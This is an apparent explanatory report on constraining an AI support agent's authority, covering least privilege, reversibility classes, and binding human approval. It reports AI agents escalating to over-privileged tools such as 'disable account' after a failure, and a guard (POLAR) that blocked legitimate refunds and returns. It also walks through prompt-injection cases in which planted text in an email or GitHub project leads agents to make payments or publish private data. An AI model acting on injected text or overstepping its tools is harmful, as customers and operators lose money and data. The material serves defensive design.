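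*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested an easier remedy, telling the model how much privilege each tool carries. This information alone often delayed the switch to a powerful tool but did not prevent it, particularly after a failure. It worked better when combined with an instruction to use the least privilege, and the paper recommends both as a supplement to outside enforcement.

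These percentages don't predict how often a real support desk would have the problem, because the scenarios were simulations that always offered an unnecessary powerful tool, and the failures were deliberate. But if "hold this login for review" times out at the retailer, the model might instead call "disable account". The retailer can prevent this by not offering that tool.

### The confused deputy at the support desk

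An insider used the patching agent's permissions to delete firewall logs, an example of the confused deputy problem. At a support desk, anyone who opens a ticket can attempt the same kind of attack, because the ticket's text reaches a model whose proposals are carried out with the company's permissions.

Surapani and colleagues trace such an attack. A user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text that requests a payment. The agent hands the request to a finance sub-agent but doesn't pass on the restriction that the task is read-only. The sub-agent makes the payment with a valid credential. The payment service correctly identifies the program that called it but cannot detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

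For this reason, they treat prompt injection as a way around authorization. Filters for malicious text are still useful, but the damage from text that gets through depends on how much authority the model has. The ownership line in the refund rule limits that authority by checking that the person who wrote the ticket bought the item, so she can't get a refund on somebody else's order by persuading the model.

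A credential could provide the same protection more thoroughly. When a ticket opens, the retailer's system could create a key that works only for that customer's orders and expires when the ticket closes. A proposal to refund someone else's blender would then fail even if the policy check lacked the ownership line. Security engineers call this the object-capability approach. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that applies it all the way from the user to the final tool.

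They also suggest that an agent that has read untrusted text should lose its permission to make changes until something reauthorizes it. Taken literally, this would stop every refund, because every ticket is untrusted text. The retailer can meet the requirement only by having the policy check authorize each refund separately. Even then, the ticket has to influence the outcome, because the customer's account of the crack is the reason for the refund.

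### Defenses for agents with varied tasks

The retailer can write its rules by hand because its feature does only a few things. A general assistant might book a flight and then edit a budget, so researchers have looked for defenses that adapt to the task. Several have used AgentDojo, a collection of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which some of the data the agent reads contains an attack.

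One approach is to generate the rules as the agent works. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose user asks it to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the policy permits only one call, a search for that email. The list includes summarizing recent messages and posting the summary to Slack, so a model proposes a wider policy. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether the new policy permits any call that the old one didn't. A narrower policy takes effect immediately, but a wider one needs approval.

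If one of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger and the agent tries to follow it, the code blocks the call because no rule in the policy permits sending email. If the attack also leads the model that proposes policies to propose broader permissions, the solver detects the expansion and whoever approves expansions can refuse it.

Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo test and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained as useful as before. On AgentDojo, only 6% of policy updates needed approval. Protection is weakest for those updates, because Progent can be set to approve every expansion automatically, which lets a manipulated model widen its own policy.

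A second approach tracks where data came from. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, which labels each piece of data by how much the system trusts its source and who may see it. Anything the model writes after reading an untrusted email is also labeled untrusted. A fixed rule can then block payments that use untrusted data.

Reading one untrusted file can lower the trust level of everything the model is working with. In the paper's tests, this blocked most of the banking tasks, such as scheduling a transaction. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable, a named container that the main model can refer to without reading its contents. For example, the model can put the variable's contents in the subject line of a payment while the rest of its working text stays trusted.

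With OpenAI's o1 model, FIDES scored 16% higher on task completion than the paper's "Basic" planner. It still failed some tasks because the model confused variable names or made an unnecessary call whose result lowered the trust level. Shah and Kathrotia cite another label-based system, RTBAS, which stopped every targeted attack on AgentDojo but completed slightly fewer tasks. *APPA* (2026) describes a later system, Prudentia, that shows the model the labels and lets it choose between vouching for untrusted data and asking a person. This probably helps Prudentia complete more tasks, but it gives part of the decision back to the model, which an attacker can influence.

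CaMeL also tracks data, and it fixes the sequence of steps. Surapani and colleagues explain that it works out the steps from the user's request and runs them in a special interpreter, so text that the agent reads later can't change them even if it influences the model. Christodorescu and colleagues add that the plan is a program, which other software can analyze before anything runs. They note that this analysis depends on tools whose effects are clear, such as "refund order". The effect of "click at this point on the screen" depends on what is there, so it is not a suitable tool.

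Fixing the plan first also works without the labels. An ordinary agent reads the result of each step before choosing the next, so an instruction hidden in a web page can redirect it. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend that a planner write out all the steps before the agent reads any outside data. The retailer could use the same plan for every refund ticket: find the order, assess the damage, propose an outcome, and write a reply. A line hidden in the ticket then couldn't add a fifth step that changes the delivery address.

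Injected text can still corrupt the data that passes between the steps. Del Rosario and colleagues describe an agent that summarizes a company report from the web and emails the summary to the chief executive. If an attacker controls the website, the agent delivers a phishing message while following its plan exactly. At the retailer, a hidden line could still distort the assessment of the damage or put a malicious link in the reply.

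### What these limits cost and what they miss

*Rules are hard to write.* Christodorescu and colleagues consider a browser agent told to post a comment on issue 745 saying the work is done. The right policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and forbids everything else on the site. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the policy has to change. But by now the agent has read text written by strangers, which could influence a model that drafts the new policy. Starting over with an empty context avoids this but loses whatever the agent has learned.

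The retailer has an easier task because it knows its handful of actions in advance. Its difficulties come from phrases in its returns policy that code can't evaluate, such as "reasonable wear" or "goodwill gesture." The retailer can either escalate cases that depend on such a phrase or replace the phrase with something measurable, such as a purchase within the last 30 days, and accept that the new rule will sometimes be unfair.

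*False refusals cost users.* *DRIFT* (2025) measured task completion on AgentDojo with and without a rule-based defense:

| Model | No attack, unprotected | No attack, with DRIFT | Under attack, unprotected | Under attack, with DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 63.6% | 57.3% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o | 70.9% | 71.6% | 55.4% | 62.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 58.2% | 52.3% | 45.6% | 42.4% |
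| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.3% | 73.4% | 52.8% | 64.2% |

When there were no attacks, DRIFT lowered the share of tasks completed by about five or six percentage points for three of the four models. Under attack, it raised the share for three of the four, probably because an attack that hijacks an agent also distracts it from its task. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gains would outweigh the losses only if about 30% of tasks contained an attack, far more than most products should expect. But this comparison counts only completed tasks, and a defense is mainly meant to prevent the harm that a successful attack would do. All four models date from 2024, so the drop in task completion may be smaller with current ones.

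The retailer's own rule will also refuse some honest customers. Someone who got the kettle as a wedding present didn't buy it, so she is refused under the ownership line. If 3% of the 490 correct refunds a day come from people in her position, the rule turns away about 15 of them. The retailer could change that line from "refuse" to "escalate," but its employees would then also receive every attempt to claim a refund on a stranger's order, and they would approve some by mistake.

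*Permissions that are harmless separately can be harmful together.* Suppose the support feature may change the email address on an account and may also send a password-reset link, both of which customers need every day. A thief could have the address changed to his own, request a reset link, and take over the account. A policy check that looks at each call separately would allow both steps.

Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack on GitHub in which an instruction planted in a public project led an agent to read its user's private projects and publish them. They would prohibit an agent from combining untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change something. The ban would last the whole session because the model may still have the data in its context after losing permission to read more.

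The retailer's feature has all three, since it reads strangers' messages, looks up customer records and sends replies. To comply, the retailer would have to split the feature. One component could read the message and fill in a few fixed fields, while another works with the customer's record and never receives the message itself.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) extends the objection to products with several agents. An agent may have no access to payroll data but be able to approve another agent's access to it, and a review of each agent's permissions could easily miss this. Parisel proposes mapping which agents can influence one another through shared files or direct messages. The map shows only possible influence, so a large company might get a long list of connections that have never caused trouble.

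*A permitted action can still be wrong.* The refund rule doesn't check whether the kettle is cracked, so it can allow a refund to a customer who sends a photo of someone else's broken kettle. Suppose that, of the ten wrong refunds proposed each day, the rule refuses two for naming the wrong order or exceeding the price, and escalates two more. The other six are unjustified but go through because they are within the limit and on the customer's own order. At $60 each, they cost $360 a day.

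Account locks have the same problem. The retailer could let the feature lock an account only if someone has logged in to it from a new device within the past day, which its software can check in its own records. This would stop a lock that the model proposes only because a message sounds suspicious. The feature could still wrongly lock the account of a customer who has just logged in on a new phone.

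### Keeping the limits current

OWASP's three root causes of excessive agency are a convenient checklist for an existing feature. If the support feature can change prices, it has too much functionality, and the retailer should remove the tool. If its key can refund any amount, it has too many permissions and needs a narrower key. If it pays refunds that nobody reviews, it may have too much autonomy, depending on the amounts. Having a person review refunds would correct this without changing the feature's authority, which the first two corrections reduce.

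The retailer can keep a table of the permissions it has granted to record who chose the $100 limit and why, since the checklist is less useful for this. The table would have one row for each workflow, with a separate level of autonomy for each kind of action. In the refund row, the feature might be allowed to read orders freely, issue refunds of up to $100 without approval, and draft refusal letters for an employee to send. The row would also list the manager responsible for these choices, the harm that remains possible, and the date the permission expires. If the permission isn't renewed, every action would need a person's approval again. The retailer should review the row early if it switches to a new model, since it based its trust on the old model's record.

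OWASP's list can expose a tool that someone forgot to remove, which would never appear in a table of deliberate choices. The table can expose a permission that made sense a year ago, when the feature handled 50 refunds a day instead of 500. Like the prompt, however, the table doesn't enforce limits. If it sets a limit of $100 but the executor's key works up to $500, the feature's authority is $500. The retailer has to compare the table with the actual settings from time to time, and where its software can't enforce a row, it should grant the feature less authority.

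## Which actions can be undone

The refund rule may allow a $60 payment, and the executor can make it within a second, but that doesn't mean the retailer could get the money back.

Reversibility is easy to confuse with permission, severity and confidence. *Permission* is whether the feature may act. It may be allowed to answer customers but have no way to take back an answer that someone has read. *Severity* is how much harm an error does. A message giving a customer the wrong opening hours does little harm but can't be unsent, while marking all 400 waiting tickets "low" could be serious but takes one command to reverse if an employee notices within a minute. *Confidence* is how likely the model estimates it is to be right. It may estimate a 99% chance that a delivery address belongs to the person asking for it, but if it is wrong, nobody can take the address back from the stranger who received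 it.

A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the ones it makes are just as hard to undo. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) point out in *Revisable by Design* that better planning cannot unsend a delivered email or reverse a settled payment. Developers can make mistakes easier to undo only by changing the tools, for example by adding a "cancel" operation, or by moving irreversible steps to the end of the task.

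### Five classes and three conditions

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give each tool call one of five reversibility classes, with a suggested policy for each:

| Class | Definition | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes no external state, within a declared boundary | Act autonomously |
| R1, restorable | A record of the prior state exists, the actor can write it back, and nobody outside the actor's control has observed the change | Act, then notify |
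| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an equivalent state that the actor accepts, at a bounded and knowable cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a human, an outside process or unbounded effort; includes changes to access, credentials, availability or physical state | Ask for each action |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, unrecoverable destruction, or another consequence that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act autonomously |

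The "actor" is whoever makes the call, with the authority it already has. R1 requires exact restoration, which is possible only under three conditions. Someone must have saved the prior state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action. The actor must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. No outsider must have seen, received or acted on the change. An audit log that lists every old value may meet the first condition, but the second fails if the feature lacks permission to write those values back.

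If a call has several effects, the most serious class applies. An unclassified call counts as R4. Except for disclosures, a company can lower an action's class by saving the prior state before each action, but if the save fails, the original class applies. The classes apply only when the tool does what the call requests, so they don't cover a payment system that pays the same refund twice because of a bug.

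### The support desk's actions

Changing a ticket's label from "high" to "low" is R1 if the ticket system keeps the old value, the feature can write it back and only employees have seen the change. A nightly program refunds every ticket labeled "damaged: yes", so removing that label restores everything only if it happens before the program runs. Adding the label therefore needs the same class as a refund unless the retailer can guarantee a correction before then.

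A wrong $60 refund is harder to classify. If the payment provider lets the retailer cancel it within an hour for a known fee, it is R2 for that hour. Once the money is in the customer's bank account, it is R3, because the retailer has to ask her to return it and recovery depends on another person. A wrongly refused refund is easier to correct, because the retailer can pay it the next day and add a few dollars for the wait.

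A sent message is R4, even if the software has a "delete" button. Suppose the feature sends one customer's address to another customer with a similar name, and an employee deletes the message two minutes later. The retailer's database is back in its earlier state, but the recipient may already have read or copied the address, and restoring a backup can't undo that.

Zhai and colleagues classify actions differently, using four classes. They count a sent email as compensable, because the sender can send a correction, and a settled payment as irreversible. They study whether an agent can still satisfy a user who changes the instructions midway, and a correction is often enough for that. It may also be enough for a customer who received the wrong return deadline, if she hasn't relied on it yet. A correction would have come too late for the Air Canada passenger, who had already bought his ticket,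 and it can't undo the disclosure of an address to a stranger.

R4 therefore covers both a leaked address and a message such as "your parcel arrives on Tuesday." If the retailer followed the suggested policy literally, an employee would have to authorize every answer to a customer. To avoid that, the retailer also has to consider severity, and perhaps authorize certain harmless kinds of message in advance.

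Waghmare and Sufi put account locks in R3 because they change someone's access, although an employee can lift a lock with one click, which would suggest R1. R3 seems right, since unlocking the account doesn't restore the time the customer lost while locked out. They acknowledge that R3 combines two things: recovery that needs a human and any effect on access.

The refund in the kettle case also sends the customer an email. Under the study's convention, the payment alone determines the refund's class because the email is an incidental notification. Someone who counted the email would choose R4, so two careful people can label the same tool differently.

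### When restoring the past erases later work

Suppose the feature rewrites a help page at nine, and an employee corrects a phone number on it at ten. At eleven, the retailer discovers that the rewrite was wrong and restores the version from before nine, which also erases the employee's correction.

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways to undo an agent's edit to a text file. The first restores the whole saved copy. The second restores it only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did. The third, a three-way merge, compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, and tries to remove only the agent's change. Each combination gave the same result on all four test files:

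| Later edit by someone else | Whole copy | Only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| In another paragraph | Erases the later edit | Stops, keeps the later edit | Removes the agent's edit, keeps the later one |
| On the same line | Erases the later edit | Stops, keeps the later edit | Stops, keeps the later edit |

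Databases had the same problem. An agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo command deleted the table along with the row. The database then matched its original state, so a test that compared only the two states would have passed. In Git, a program that records successive versions of files, a contributor saved a version after the agent had saved one. The command to undo the latest version removed the contributor's version from the top of the history and left the agent's in place.

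A safer approach for the retailer is to restore single fields conditionally, setting the label back to "high" only if it is still "low." In the study's database tests, these updates restored the old value when someone had edited another row, and did nothing when someone had edited the same row. The tests didn't cover two people writing at the same moment. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that reversing one agent's actions gets harder when other agents are acting on the same data, because the agents may have to coordinate.

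A tool's name isn't enough to determine whether its action can be undone. When the researchers closed a browser tab with unsaved text and reopened it, text in a plain text box was restored in the Chromium and Firefox versions they tested, but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three.

### How reliable the labels are

The study's registry covers 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The labels are drafts, which Waghmare and Sufi wrote and audited with the help of AI. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 and rated all but two:

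| Class | Tools in the registry | Share | Draft labels that the review matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 | 62.1% | 28 of 34 |
| R1 | 31 | 5.8% | 1 of 31 |
| R2 | 18 | 3.4% | 5 of 16 |
| R3 | 39 | 7.3% | 11 of 33 |
| R4 | 115 | 21.5% | 30 of 34 |

Of the 203 tools that change anything, 57% are R4. The registry counts tools, not how often agents use them, so this figure doesn't show how often agents take irreversible actions. In Anthropic's sample of live tool calls, 0.8% were irreversible.

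The review matched 75 of the 148 labels it rated, gave 67 a higher class and 6 a lower one. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, so it overrepresents the difficult classes. If the match rates for each class held across the whole registry, about 74% of all labels would match. The review also wasn't independent, because Sufi is a coauthor of the study and approved an AI system's suggestions in batches for 139 of the 148 ratings. Waghmare and Sufi say that the match rate does not measure accuracy.

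The disagreement over R1 is the most worrying result for a company that wants to use the classes, because R1 is the only class that lets a feature change something first and tell people later. Of the 31 tools classed as R1, the review kept one there and moved 15 to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4. Some of these reclassifications came from different assumptions about who could see or reverse a change. The retailer knows this about its own systems, but that information isn't available from a public registry.

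MCP lets developers attach hints to a tool, such as "read-only" or "destructive." Translating these hints into classes for 481 tools produced 118 results that differed from the draft labels. For 61 tools, the difference determined whether an agent would have to ask before acting. None of the hints can mark an action as compensable.

Waghmare and Sufi tested the classes by replaying 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The runs came from AgentDojo and from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. They compared a simple rule that requires confirmation before any call that writes something with a guard based on the classes. Once an agent has read data, the guard treats any call that could send data out as R4 unless the destination is on an approved list.

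Attacks had succeeded in 47 of the runs, and in 29 of these the researchers could identify the harmful action. The guard would have asked for approval before all 29, compared with 18 for the read/write rule. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard would have asked 1,904 times and the rule 1,895 times. But the guard caught the extra 11 only because it treated web visits as a way for data to leak, since a web address can carry information to whoever runs the site. When the researchers treated web visits as ordinary reading, the guard caught 18, the same as the rule.

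A support desk would have gained nothing from the guard in this test. In the 456 retail runs, none of which contained an attack, each method asked for approval 776 times, or 1.7 times per conversation. Saving files before changing them removed only one of the 1,904 requests. The replay can't show what would have happened after a request, because nobody approved or refused anything, and a refusal could have changed the rest of the run.

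### Searching for a way back

Software can also look for a way to reverse an action when the model proposes it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a person first records, for each tool, which other tools reverse its effects, under what conditions and with what loss. When the model proposes a call, the software checks these records against the current state of the data and tries to assemble a series of calls that would undo it.

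Each step in the sequence gets a score from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores the confidence the person assigned to that record. For a step that only compensates, the software multiplies the confidence by one minus the loss, so a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1 give 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. Permanently using something up or sending something outside scores 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the call if that is below 0.80.

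Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks from τ²-bench. Average task scores improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task type. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.35 to 0.46 on airline tasks, but the score of gpt-oss-120B, a much larger model, fell from 0.46 to 0.21 on retail tasks. The retail calls that POLAR blocked most often were returns and exchanges, which customers are entitled to request. If the support desk's refunds counted as outside effects, as those returns did, POLAR would block all 500 a day, including the 490 correct ones.

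It isn't clear that searching for an inverse contributed anything. The airline's tools have no exact inverses, so a variant of POLAR limited to exact inverses blocked nearly every change. This variant raised scores by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same tests, so blocking almost everything worked about as well as searching. The researchers also never executed the inverse sequences, so nobody knows how many would have succeeded, and the scores measure completed tasks rather than prevented harm.

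POLAR and the declared classes both depend on a person's judgment about each tool. POLAR can also consider the current situation, for example by accepting an inverse only while some condition still holds. Its main weakness for a support desk is that it refuses actions such as paying refunds and answering people, which are the desk's job, so asking an employee makes more sense there. POLAR has a version that asks the user for consent, but Kang and colleagues withheld its results because their archived figures conflicted with those they had submitted.

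### Acting first and reviewing afterwards

If an action is easy to undo, a company might let the feature act and have a person check the result later. *GOEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for this approach, which it called "post-facto validation," and presented software to support it.

The paper first argues that a result is easier to judge than a proposal. Most people can't tell what a piece of code will do by reading it, but they can see what it did. The paper compares this to tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe, but concedes that for an audit report, checking the process may be better. An employee can judge a label or a rewritten help page by its result, because any mistake is visible at a glance. A refund is more like the audit report, because the result, "$60 paid," contains no more information than the proposal did. A reviewer still has to open the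 photo and the order.

The argument also requires that someone can undo the action, or that its worst outcome is tolerable. Patil and colleagues give the example of deleting a Slack message, but under the conditions for exact restoration, this undoes the message only if nobody has read it. They accept that an email can't be unsent after some time, so they propose limiting what the model can reach in such cases. A user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but keep the model away from her bank. Their software limited access crudely, by looking for a service's name in the user's request and supplying the credentials for that service. A request to send a Slack message therefore gave the model access to Slack, with no limit on which message it sent.

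Payments and messages often cannot truly be undone because they are outside the agent's control once sent, as *Always-On Agents* (2026) explains. This survey of agents that keep memory between tasks found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any way to roll back a change.

GOEX can have a language model write an undo operation for each action, but that operation may not work. With outside services, GOEX records whether the undo worked, accepting that the model may be wrong once for each kind of call. With files, it first tries the action and its undo on an isolated copy. Copying a whole database would take too many resources, so the model generates a minimal version for the trial. Both tests therefore depend on the model as well. Developers who need a guarantee can supply their own list of undo operations, which is the better choice for a support desk with a handful of actions.

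Finally, someone has to notice the mistake before other work depends on it. Programmers can do this well. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. They were probably watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong. Nobody watches a support desk that closely, and its customers report only some of the errors. A customer who can't log in will complain within minutes, but one who received $60 by mistake has little reason to mention it.

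The argument therefore holds for labels and internal pages, provided that someone checks them the same day, but it is weak for refunds and fails for messages. A wrong account lock is hard to make up for, but if a thief is spending a customer's store credit, waiting for a review may do more harm. The retailer could reduce the harm from a wrong lock by blocking only purchases and leaving the rest of the account open.

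### Holding an action before it takes effect

GOEX can also make database changes inside a transaction, so that they stay provisional until the user accepts them. If she rejects them, the database discards them and nothing needs reversing, but other users may have to wait for her decision.

The retailer can do something similar with messages by holding each one for ten minutes before sending it. Until it is sent, the message is a draft on the retailer's own system, and deleting it restores the earlier state exactly. The message therefore counts as R1 during the hold and as R4 once it is sent.

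A delay is useful only if someone or something checks the message in the meantime. Suppose 960 of the desk's 1,400 routine cases get a written answer, spread evenly over eight hours. With a ten-minute delay, about 20 messages would be waiting at any time. An employee who needs 30 seconds for each could just keep up, but would have no time for other work. Software can do part of this work by searching each draft for another customer's address and comparing the drafts with one another. One promise of a 60-day return period may look normal, but twelve within ten minutes suggest that the feature has retrieved the wrong policy, and the retailer can still stop all twelve.

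*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and Liu, 2026) applies this idea to whole tasks. Its system holds an agent's outgoing effects and checks the complete sequence before releasing any. That could catch the account thief who has the email address changed and then requests a password-reset link, because the check would cover both steps together. Chen and colleagues report fewer failures with irreversible effects, with a modest increase in approvals and waiting time.

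Circumstances can change while an action waits for release. If the feature proposes a refund at 10:00 and an employee pays the same refund by hand at 10:05, releasing the proposed refund at 10:10 pays the customer twice. The policy check has to run again at release. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a service that does this by rejecting stale proposals.

Delaying a lock by ten minutes would give a thief ten more minutes. The retailer could instead lock the account immediately and have the lock expire after an hour unless an employee confirms it. A customer locked out by mistake would then be locked out for an hour at most, but a real thief would get back in if no employee looked at the case in time.

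## Human approval that binds and that reviewers can sustain

Several of the safeguards so far end with an employee deciding a case, such as whether to confirm a lock before it expires or whether the owner of the coffee machine gets her $240. This protects customers only if the employee checks the case and the product then does what she approved and nothing she refused. Software can enforce her decision, but it can't ensure that she reads the case before deciding.

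### What "Alice approved" leaves out

Suppose the employee's name is Alice, and the support desk's log contains the line "10:04, refund, Alice approved." The line doesn't record whether the refund was $240 or $2,400, which returns policy applied, or whether Alice opened the photo. It also doesn't authorize anything, because the executor never reads it. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that a log describes past events, while an executor needs a record it can check before it acts.

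This was less of a problem when people did the work themselves. A programmer who approved a change to shared code typically merged it under her own login, so the same person approved the change and made it. When an agent does the work, Alice may click "approve" in one program while another program holds the key to the payment system. If the agent can use that key, it can send the money without her approval.

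In the design that Bindschaedler and colleagues propose, every approval goes into a ledger, a list that software can add to but can't rewrite. The executor takes an irreversible action only if the ledger holds a decision that meets four conditions:

1. *It covers the route that the case took.* Refunds of up to $500 might need an employee's approval, and larger ones a supervisor's. Before the case runs, ordinary code checks that every route to a payment includes the right kind of approval. When the payment is due, the executor compares the steps that the software actually took with those routes. Alice's approval of a replacement kettle wouldn't count toward a refund, and her approval of an $800 refund wouldn't count at all. The list of steps comes from the software that ran them, never from the model.

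2. *It refers to the right version of the rules.* The software fixes the version when the case opens, along with the earlier ledger entries that the decision may draw on. This prevents later arguments over which rules Alice was applying. It also appears to mean that if the retailer tightens its rules at noon because of a fraud, cases that opened in the morning keep the old ones, so the retailer would have to cancel those cases itself.

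3. *The item is the one she approved.* The record includes a hash of the approved proposal, a short string that software computes from its contents. Changing one digit of the amount produces a different hash.

4. *Any reuse of an earlier decision is safe.* The software may apply an old approval to a new case if the rules haven't changed, the two cases match on everything relevant, and the original reviewer's authority is still valid. It must then write a new record that points to the original decision. It can't base one reused decision on another, so every chain leads directly back to a person's decision or to an automatic rule that the retailer has declared in advance.

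If any condition fails, the executor refuses to act, and the case can go back to a person.

### A refund edited after approval

The customer returns the coffee machine but keeps the milk jug. The feature proposes a refund of $240, and Alice lowers it to $220 and approves it. The software records separate hashes of the original proposal, her change and the result. The executor can now pay only the $220 refund.

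Ten minutes later the customer writes again. The feature processes the ticket a second time and puts $240 back into the proposal. If the product stored only "approved: yes" on the ticket, the executor would pay the $240 under Alice's earlier approval. With the hash, the new proposal doesn't match the approved one, so the executor refuses to pay and Alice has to review the new proposal.

The same thing would happen if a colleague corrected a typo in the order number after Alice's approval. Having to approve the payment again would be irritating, but a hash can't distinguish a harmless edit from a harmful one, and a second approval takes less time than recovering a payment from a stranger.

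A matching hash also doesn't show that the facts are unchanged, so the retailer has to repeat its policy check immediately before paying, as it does for any refund it has held back.

### Replaying 271,035 old decisions

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design on public records of past decisions. They used 33,056 code changes written by agents, 236,532 machine translations that people had edited for Wikipedia, and 1,447 suggestions from a writing assistant. None came from a product that used the design. They converted each decision into the record the design would have produced, then tried to reconstruct the item from that record.

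In all 252,386 cases where the data included the final item, the reconstructed version had the same hash as the recorded one. This shows that the records can preserve what somebody decided on, which is useful to an auditor. Any correct implementation should achieve this, and it does not show whether the decisions were good.

Applying old decisions to matching new cases would have avoided 0.9% of the code reviews, 16.8% of the translation reviews and 72.0% of the decisions on writing suggestions. But in about 38% of the writing decisions it would have avoided, the person had chosen differently from the earlier case. The software matched writing cases by the preceding text and the prompt template, but not by the suggestion itself, which probably explains part of the disagreement. The retailer would make the same mistake if it matched kettle claims by product and price but not by photo.

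The researchers also tested the code that checks routes on 999 artificial workflow plans. It accepted every sound plan and rejected every plan in which they had planted a fault, such as a missing approval.

Bindschaedler and colleagues did not run the design in a live product or try to get around the executor. The public data contained no proof of any reviewer's authority, so they invented credentials to test the authority check. The design also assumes that only the executor can reach the key. The researchers note that programming assistants such as Claude Code can typically access the user's own credentials when they run commands, so an agent could take the action without consulting the ledger.

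### Refusals, lost approvals and silence

A reviewer's decision should determine whether an action happens. Most safety tests check only whether rejections stop actions, but failing to issue a refund that a reviewer approved is also an error. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of decision in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*.

In this test, three models each handled 100 simulated retail cases twice, once with an approval and once with a rejection. None of the 300 rejected actions took place, and 293 of the 300 approved actions were complete by the end of the run. In one of the seven failures, a model with approval to cancel two orders cancelled one and then asked again about the other. At least one of the seven was defensible, because the model had found a price difference and asked the customer to confirm it.

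The software around the models lost far more approved actions. CrewAI, a framework for building agents, left out 336 of 672 approved actions when it resumed certain workflows after a pause, because it had saved the approvals but had not put the approved steps back on its list of work. A repaired copy completed all 672. When the researchers approved two cancellations in one reply, Google's Agent Development Kit carried out only one of them, in all three tasks they tried and with each of the three models. It carried out both when the approvals arrived separately.

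At the retailer, a lost approval would be easy to overlook. Alice approves the refund and the log records her approval, but the refund isn't paid, and nobody notices until the customer complains. Comparing each day's approvals with the payment system's own list of refunds would find such cases by evening.

Other approvals took effect after they should have lapsed. In a simulated bank, Deng and colleagues approved a transfer on condition that the account kept a certain reserve. Another payment then reduced the balance. A third framework, Agno, made the transfer anyway in all four test cases for each model. When the researchers withdrew an approval and gave a new instruction, Agno still carried out the old transfer before processing the new text.

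They also tested public templates from n8n, the workflow platform that Tang and colleagues studied. In 59 templates, they could compare what happened after approval and after rejection. Four carried out the action after a rejection. Three of these sent a customer a message, queued a video or published a post without checking the person's answer. The fourth followed its rejection branch, but that branch wrote "Approved" into the record. All four contain a human gate, so a program that only looks for gates would count them as safe.

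These figures don't measure how common such faults are, because the researchers selected cases likely to expose problems and templates whose approval steps they could interpret. The 672 approvals also came from only 42 source cases, repeated under different conditions. But the faults are real, and a company can test for them with little effort. The retailer could reject one test refund in every workflow and then check the payment system, since the log would show a rejection even if the refund went through.

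Deng and colleagues excluded failures that depended on a timeout, so their study offers no evidence on what products do when nobody answers an approval request. The retailer has to choose what happens then. If silence counts as approval or refusal, the feature will pay or deny refunds without anyone reviewing them. For a refund, it is better to keep the case open, pass it to another employee and tell the customer that it will take longer. Approvals should also expire, so that a refund Alice approved before a week-long outage isn't paid afterward without someone reviewing it again.

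How a system treats unanswered requests matters most when employees have more cases than they can read. If 600 cases arrive in a day and Alice gets through 360, the outcome of the other 240 depends on the timeout rule.

### Prompts that people approve unread

Programmers have more experience than most people of approving an agent's actions, because programming assistants often ask them for permission. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports in which such agents damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. Inadequate human review was among the causes in 105 of them. In 80 reports the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide, with some reports involving both.

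One of the uninformative prompts asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py". This is a routine command, but it runs whatever code the file contains, so a user could read the prompt carefully and still not know what she was approving. People usually post such reports after something has gone wrong, not after they have stopped a bad command. The 105 reports therefore show how review fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

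For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something." These answers are self-reported, so people probably review requests less carefully than they say. But 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. That suggests they save their attention for requests that look dangerous, which works only if the prompt makes the danger visible.

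Salerno and colleagues also cite a figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission prompts. Like the support desk's overturn rate, this figure means little without a count of the bad requests among those approved, although people often take it as a sign of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing too many.

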